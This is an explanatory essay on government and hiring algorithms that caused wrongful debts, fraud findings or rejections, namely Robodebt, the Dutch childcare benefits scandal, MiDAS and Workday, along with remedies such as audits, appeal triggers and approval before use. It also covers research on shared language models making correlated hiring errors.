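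Averaging works only for people with steady incomes. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13, when she truthfully reported no income. The software would spread her A$13,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (an invented rate), she would appear to owe A$175 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in total, when she owes nothing. The cleaner's office made the opposite mistake by treating three months' wages as one month's income.

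The government had warnings about Robodebt before the scheme started. Beach (2026), the judge in the latest compensation case, quotes the findings of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy had stressed that the law was based on actual fortnightly income, and policy staff had warned that averaging could produce wrong debts. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, an Australian financial regulator.

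People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won, but this didn't stop Robodebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. In a speech published by the Australian Department of Social Services as *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in the next government said the inquiry had counted at least 424 tribunal cases that went against income averaging. The government neither appealed nor changed its policy.

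The department had reasons to accept its losses at the tribunal's first tier. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, whereas first-tier decisions were not public and the department felt free to reject their reasoning. Losing also cost little. The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$2,000 each. At that average, 424 defeats would have cost it less than A$1 million. An agency can similarly protect a bad rule by cancelling a debt just before a hearing, because the claimant then has nothing left to dispute and no judge decides whether the rule is lawful.

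The department's appeals manager told the inquiry that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions a year for each person. Her staff had other work, but they could have seen the problem by reading only a few of the decisions on averaging.

In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. A class action had begun that month, and the Federal Court found the method unlawful before the end of the year. The government refunded or cancelled debts, and a first settlement of about A$112 million followed in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents about what officials had known, including many that the victims' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to reopen the case, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million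 in compensation.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily (2026). Those who paid towards an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving harm. People who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid must show harm and get A$1,000. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Gordon Legal, the law firm running the settlement, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will therefore wait almost nine years after robodebt ended to be paid.

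### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare allowances in advance and checked later whether parents had qualified. If a parent couldn't prove that she had met one condition, such as paying her own share of the costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, so a small mistake could cost her tens of thousands of euros. The authority chose which applications to check using a risk model that included Dutch citizenship as a factor, and this made people without it more likely to face these demands.

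The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so they could lose even if the judge read every document they sent. In Australia, by contrast, the tribunal had recognised that the department's rule was wrong, but the department kept using it. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority's practice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

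More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the recovery agency finished its main assessments at the end of 2025, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that about 60% of victims had received exactly this amount and 40% had received more. The average was about €40,400, and the total was over €1.7 billion. The government also cancelled victims' debts to public bodies and paid off their arrears on private debts. Families that used every scheme except the one for further damage received an average of about €117,500, according to a government answer in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publications site.

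Compensation for further damage, such as illness, is going slowly. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that a foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 for all eligible people to get an offer by the end of 2027. That target will probably be missed. Each year of delay costs about €200 million, according to *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (Dagblad010, 2026). The total budget is approaching €12 billion, according to *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (NPO Radio 1).

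The group entitled to compensation may also grow. The court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by one victim's children, who had brought the case. On 3 December three members of parliament asked the government about this new ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a $52 million computer system called MiDAS decide by itself that claimants had committed fraud. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked these findings and that it had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The state seized some people's wages and tax refunds to recover the money.

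About 40,000 people faced accusations, and a news report in the AI Incident Database puts the error rate "as high as 93%". At that rate, about 37,000 of the accusations would have been false. Staff had little chance to notice the errors because nobody reviewed the findings before they took effect. Someone who appealed could clear her own name, but the software would keep issuing accusations against others on the same basis.

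A class action began in 2015. Four years later, Michigan's Supreme Court limited it to people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, so someone whose tax refund the state had seized in 2014 could not take part. That left 8,205 people eligible, and 3,206 of them filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. The settlement pays the claimants more than the state took from them, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). However, the claimants are only about 8% of the people the system accused.

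### Who has to ask for repayment?

Repairing the effects of a bad rule takes longer than stopping it because the agency has to find and pay a great many people. In all three cases, the agency finished paying years after it stopped using the rule, partly because it had to decide what each person was owed. In the Netherlands, a full assessment added nothing to the €30,000 minimum for about 60% of recognised victims. Australia's settlement avoids some of this work by letting people choose between a small fixed sum now and an assessment later. That seems the better design, although the fixed sum is so low that people with serious losses will have to wait for an assessment.

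Agencies can also miss people by requiring them to come forward. In Michigan, 61% of those eligible for the settlement never claimed. In Australia, 125,000 people registered, at most 29% of those with unlawful debts. One objector told the court that the first settlement had not required registration, and that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise that this one did. An agency has a record of the money it took, so it can usually refund people without waiting for a claim. But its records don't show whether they also lost their homes or became ill, so it is hard to compensate them for that kind of harm without a claim.

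According to the broadcaster SBS, the Royal Commission doubted that a compensation scheme for Robodebt was workable because it would be too complex, and recommended raising welfare payments instead. Higher payments would help people who receive benefits now, but they would miss the many Robodebt victims who have left the system and would also go to some people who were never victims.

### Audits under Local Law 144

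An audit is an outside check on how a system behaves across many cases, so in principle it can find errors that no single appeal reveals. New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws to require audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers who use such software to replace or substantially assist human decisions must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

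The auditor calculates what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, then divides each share by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

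For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of these audits, because the city keeps no central collection. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Many of the others may have decided that the law doesn't cover them. It applies only if the software's output is the sole or most important factor, or overrides other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies largely judge this for themselves.

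Of the audits they found, 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Missing data makes the other results hard to trust, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected S of the A applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x).

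If 40 of 100 women are selected and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. Those limits assume that all 50 are women and that either none or all of them were selected. If the men's rate is 50%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. Under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could fall below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

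Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide bias completely:

| Invented example | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Reception jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

A tool that steers men and women into different jobs gets a perfect score in the last row. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Auditors who lacked enough real data could use test data, and in at least one case they generated the applicants' scores at random, so the result had no bearing on how the tool treats applicants.

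The city did little to catch bad audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform. The city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The review called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommendations. The department now has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher investigations, including of algorithmic decisions.

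Even a perfect bias audit might have missed Robodebt. Averaging income harmed people with irregular earnings, who belong to every sex and race, so the ratios between groups might have looked fine. To find the error, an auditor would have had to recalculate a sample of debts from people's payslips and compare them with the agency's figures. For a benefits agency, that accuracy check may be more valuable than any comparison between groups.

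### Assessments, registers and ombudsmen

An impact assessment is a written study, made before a system goes into use, of whom it could harm and how. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete one and publish the results. Publication is important because it lets people outside the government look for flaws. The Australian government had something like an assessment in the legal and policy advice of 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left it out. If the agency had had to publish that advice, a welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw before the first debt notice was sent.

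Public registers list the systems an agency uses. They would help most with software that people don't know about, since lawyers and journalists can't examine a system they have never heard of. Amsterdam described Smart Check in its register, but many governments are far from having a full list. New York City still has no complete inventory of its AI tools, three years after the comptroller first criticised its approach, according to City & State New York (2026). By 2017, a register would have told Australians little they didn't already know about Robodebt, which the government continued despite extensive newspaper coverage.

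Ombudsmen can compare many complaints and investigate a practice without waiting for someone to win a case. But they usually depend on the agency for information and can only recommend changes. The Dutch ombudsman's 2017 report didn't end the all-or-nothing rule. In Australia, the Royal Commission found that an ombudsman's report on Robodebt was shaped by deception involving the welfare policy department. To check an agency's account, an ombudsman needs a sample of case files and the power to demand original documents.

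### Collective lawsuits

Few people would hire a lawyer over a A$2,000 debt, but a lawsuit over 400,000 such debts is worthwhile. A class action also challenges the rule that produced the debts. An agency is less likely to end the case by cancelling one debt, because thousands of other people have the same claim.

These lawsuits are expensive, however. Australia's second settlement comes to A$548.5 million, including A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The company that helped to fund the case gets another A$35 million out of the compensation. Together, these three amounts could take about a fifth of the total. The outcome also depends heavily on what evidence the victims' lawyers can obtain. In the first settlement, they accepted A$112 million without knowing what many of the government's documents contained, and only a public inquiry with stronger powers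 got those documents released. A court can also exclude most victims because of timing, regardless of whether the system wronged them, as happened in Michigan.

People usually sue after the harm has happened, so lawsuits work better for making agencies pay for large errors than for finding those errors early.

### When should appeals trigger a wider review?

Tribunals identified Robodebt's flaw more than two years before the scheme ended. A rule could have forced the department to act on their decisions. For example, an agency that loses five appeals for the same reason could be required to either appeal to a higher court or apply the ruling to everyone affected, and to stop using the disputed method in the meantime. Carney's five decisions alone would have triggered this rule.

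In the invented benefits office, five successful appeals over back pay would trigger a review of every refusal that followed a sudden jump in income. If 150 of the 1,100 refusals fitted that description and each took an hour to check, the review would take 150 hours.

For such a rule to work, settlements and cancelled debts have to count as losses, or the agency will concede cases to avoid a fifth loss. Someone outside the agency, such as the tribunal, should record the reason for each loss, since the agency could otherwise describe the same mistake in five different ways. The threshold should rise with the number of appeals, because an agency with 13,000 decisions a year will lose some for similar reasons by chance. If one tribunal member gets the law wrong, the agency can appeal, and a higher court's ruling would settle the question publicly for everybody.

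Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations aim to stop officials ignoring tribunal decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56, at least in principle. Two years after the report, the welfare organisation ACOSS complained that the government had not implemented them all, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

This kind of trigger would have done little to help Dutch parents while the highest court was upholding the rule against them. It also depends on people appealing. Random checks of unchallenged decisions would be better at finding errors when people don't appeal.

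### Approval before use

Green wants governments to prevent these errors by moving from human oversight of single decisions to institutional oversight of the whole system. An agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the task or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. If the agency proposes human review, it would have to show evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would also have to publish the justification and win approval through a democratic public review before using the system.

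The evidence requirement would have been a serious obstacle for two of the three systems. Michigan would have had to test MiDAS on past cases, which would have exposed an error rate anywhere near 93%. The Australian department would have had to show that averaging produced correct debts for people with irregular work, which it could not do.

Democratic approval is a weaker safeguard when the people affected are unpopular. Robodebt grew out of a campaign by a minister who said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the public might well have approved it in a vote in 2015. Green's condition about fundamental rights is supposed to prevent this, but it only works if a court or regulator can block a system the public wants.

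The most obvious objection is cost, because writing the justification, testing the system and holding a public review would take money and staff, and most systems will never fail as badly as Robodebt. But the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the scheme has instead cost it more than A$2.4 billion, some of which was money it should never have taken. If one in fifty schemes of that size went as badly, and reviews caught half of these failures, a review would save an average of A$24 million per scheme. For a small system that only decides whom to ask for payslips, much less money is at stake, and a short assessment would be enough.

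Delay can also harm people. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can be more accurate, fair and consistent than public servants, and while an agency waits for approval, its staff keep making mistakes that a good system would prevent. This harm is a reason to set deadlines for the review and to let the agency test the system on real cases without acting on the results. The test would also produce evidence the review needs. But the harm from delay is a poor reason to skip the review, because wrong decisions made at scale are slow to undo, as the Dutch recovery operation shows.

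The objection about audit quality is harder to answer, because Local Law 144 also required independent evidence and publication, and the resulting audits were often of little use. An agency could satisfy Green's rules with a weak study and a public consultation that few people read. Gerchick and colleagues propose fixes for the audits, such as a standard format, a central public collection and a ban on overwriting old results. The comptroller's staff also found many more problems than the city did using the same documents, so careful enforcement can help even when the rules are poor. Still, Green asks agencies to prove that human oversight works before relying on it, and governments should hold institutional oversight to the same standard. They could start by giving reviewers a system with known faults and counting how many the reviewers find.

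## What changes when many organisations use the same model?

Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people because one agency applied one rule to all of them. Separate organisations can cause similar harm without any central decision if they all buy the same software. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

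Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 30%. Qualified applicants receive seven offers on average in both cases. But with the shared model, 70% of them receive ten offers, nine of which are of little use to someone who can take only one job, and 30% receive none.

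Real cases lie between these extremes. Employers that share a model may use different settings, which makes their errors less alike, while separate models may wrongly reject the same people. Suppose a fifth of qualified applicants have unusual CVs, and each of ten separate models rejects these applicants with probability 0.9 and other qualified applicants with probability 0.15. Each model still wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants overall. But even if the models err independently within each group, all ten reject about 7% of qualified applicants (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰), more than 10,000 times the share they would all reject if their errors were fully independent.

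### How a more accurate tool can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what each organisation would use alone. An invented example shows how. Two employers, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, of whom one is excellent and two are ordinary. Each employer's own tool ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A shared tool does better, at 70%, 15% and 15%. An employer's chance of hiring her is then:

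| | Other employer uses its own tool | Other employer uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own tool | 44% | 40.5% |
| Employer uses the shared tool | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each employer does better with the shared tool, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the chance that one of them hires her is 85%, compared with 88% if both keep their own tools. When the first employer overlooks her, a second employer with its own tool assesses her afresh, whereas one using the shared tool takes the next name on the same list.

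A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs this loss. If the shared tool ranked her first 80% of the time and second 10%, one of the employers would hire her 90% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in one model of a hiring market and concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theory shows that harm is possible, but not how much there is in practice, which depends partly on how often models make the same mistakes.

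### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022) that machine-learning systems built from shared components can produce more uniform outcomes. A year later, Connor Toups and colleagues reported uniform outcomes in commercially deployed systems. Neither result establishes what happens when employers use language models from different companies.

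*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

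The researchers then had 20 language models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same model, 75% would get none, because they would all interview the same people. Using different models therefore shuts out far fewer applicants than using a single model, but far more than independent choices would. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, so this figure is not an error rate.

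The same study simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 vacancies, so the same number of people went without a job however employers chose. Employers were least successful at hiring the applicants whom human raters had scored highest when every employer used the same model. They were most successful with the latest model from each company, even though those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, so accuracy can matter more than variety. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one doubled a person's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. This smaller benefit is fairer to people who have no time to send 30 applications, but worse for someone whom the model underrates.

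These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten newer open models from different companies. Each model chose between two invented job candidates, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate. If the models had chosen by independent coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded.

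The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Exclusion rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this increase is probably benign, because post-training also made the models give more weight to qualifications, and good judges should agree on which candidates are weak. The age gap is more worrying. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, even though both groups had the same skills and work history. An older applicant who faces this bias at one employer may well face it at the next, even if the second employer uses another company's model. The experiment used short profiles and fairly small models, so the gap could be larger or smaller in real hiring.

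### What is wrong with being rejected everywhere?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision usually isn't a serious moral wrong in itself. An employer who dislikes a certain font on CVs is foolish, but the applicant can go elsewhere. The decision becomes a serious wrong when the same arbitrary rule, or several rules based on the same data, shuts someone out of a wide range of opportunities without good reason. On this view, the exclusion is wrong whether or not the people excluded share a race or sex. Kyle Behm, the jobseeker who failed a personality test, eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm.

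The obvious objection is that consistency is normally a virtue. People complain when two caseworkers treat the same payslips differently, and an applicant who gets a job only because one employer's software made a different mistake has been lucky rather than fairly treated. Raghavan, a co-author of the 2021 proof, develops this defence with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than separate ones would, though it may exclude different people. Once the first employer has hired the top-ranked applicant, the next can hire the runner-up. They also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone some chance of a job, since some applicants are better qualified than others.

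Their argument is convincing for a market with a fixed number of jobs. It is weaker for loans, benefits and platform accounts, where an organisation typically accepts everyone who passes a threshold. If ten lenders wrongly refuse the same borrower, her loan doesn't necessarily go to someone else. Even in hiring, the argument is about how many people are excluded and barely addresses the harm to someone excluded by mistake. The runner-up gets the next job, but an excellent applicant whom the shared model ranks near the bottom doesn't. Consistency is valuable when the rule is sound, but Creel and Hellman are objecting to unsound rules.

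### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of these issues is an American lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, in some cases within hours.

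Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the court first had to decide whether discrimination law covered it. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court asked before ruling who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that screened out everyone from historically Black colleges. In July 2024 the court held that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises both findings. The court dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the claim of disparate impact.

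Under the agent theory, the maker of a spreadsheet isn't liable if an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and ignores the older ones. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin applied the same reasoning to any Workday customer that screens people only by criteria it chose itself. She let Mobley invite others to join his age discrimination claim if they were at least 40 and had applied since September 2020, and if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

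In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive (2026) reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal against that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

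Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the lawsuit. The plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

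That last point is Workday's strongest, but showing whether the features made a difference would require comparing rejection rates among similarly qualified people. Age is especially hard to study because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't record it, and their expert did not analyse it. A long run of rejections also doesn't prove much by itself. According to the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, about 4 in 10,000 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer by chance alone. The true share is bound to be higher, since most people stop applying once they have a job.

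If Workday is right about its features, its customers do not all use one model in the same way. The software could still treat older applicants unfairly. Lin has so far decided only that the plaintiffs may try to prove their case.

### One appeal or one repair

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and a shared model wrongly rejects 300 of them everywhere. One of the 300 persuades an employer to read her CV properly and gets an interview. Her other nine rejections stand, and the employer has no reason to tell its competitors about the mistake. Correcting every wrongful rejection this way would take 3,000 appeals. If the vendor instead finds and repairs a fault that causes half of the errors, it corrects 1,500 decisions at once. Similarly, the manufacturer of the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness could change the prediction target for every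 customer.

A faulty update would spread just as widely. If it raised the error rate from 30% to 35%, every employer would reject the same additional 50 qualified people.

A shared model can also make errors harder to notice. When employers use different models, an applicant rejected by one employer may be hired by another and do well, which is evidence that the first employer's model was wrong. If a shared model leads every employer to reject her, no such evidence exists. However, Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect in one shared ranking than in the combined effect of many. That is plausible if investigators can access the ranking, but the Mobley plaintiffs have spent more than three years trying to establish what Workday's software did to them.

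### Variety, lotteries and duties on vendors

Some critics want to ban any one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. The simulations by Kim and colleagues suggest that this would reduce exclusion, but buying from different companies does not guarantee different judgements. Bone and colleagues recommend that organisations do some of the post-training with their own data instead of the usual public datasets, but few small employers could afford that. Using a variety of models could also make decisions less accurate if some of the models are worse. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one that averages their scores, which could match or beat the accuracy of separate ones, though they are unsure whether it is practical. Every organisation would still have the same ranking of applicants, so this would not solve the problem of exclusion.

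Creel prefers that employers choose partly at random. For example, an employer with 50 interview places could give 40 to the top-scoring applicants and draw the other 10 by lot from the next 40. Someone in that borderline group at ten employers would have a 94% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Each employer would have to hold its own draw, since one draw by the vendor would again exclude the same people everywhere. This should lower the quality of interviewees only slightly, because a model can barely distinguish between borderline applicants. But the lottery does nothing for people whom the model underrates so much that they never enter the draw. It would also be a bad way to decide on benefits, because a person who qualifies for a payment is entitled to it.

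Duties on vendors would do more for people whom the model confidently underrates. A vendor could be required to collect successful challenges from all its customers, investigate when several point to the same fault, and tell every customer when it finds one. No single employer could do this, because each sees only its own applicants. Employers can't reopen jobs they have already filled, but once told of a fault they could invite the affected applicants to apply again. Regulators could also compare results across employers. Kim and colleagues note that little research has examined whether companies share algorithms or errors, even where laws such as New York's require each employer to audit its own tool.

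Such duties would require changes to contracts. Workday told the court that its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' data except under a court order. Lawmakers could limit the duty to the data a vendor needs to find a fault, such as scores and the outcomes of challenges, with names removed. They would also have to avoid making compliance so expensive that only the largest vendors survive, which would increase the concentration they were worried about. Employers should remain liable too. Otherwise, an employer could switch on a feature it knows is biased and leave the vendor to pay for the harm.
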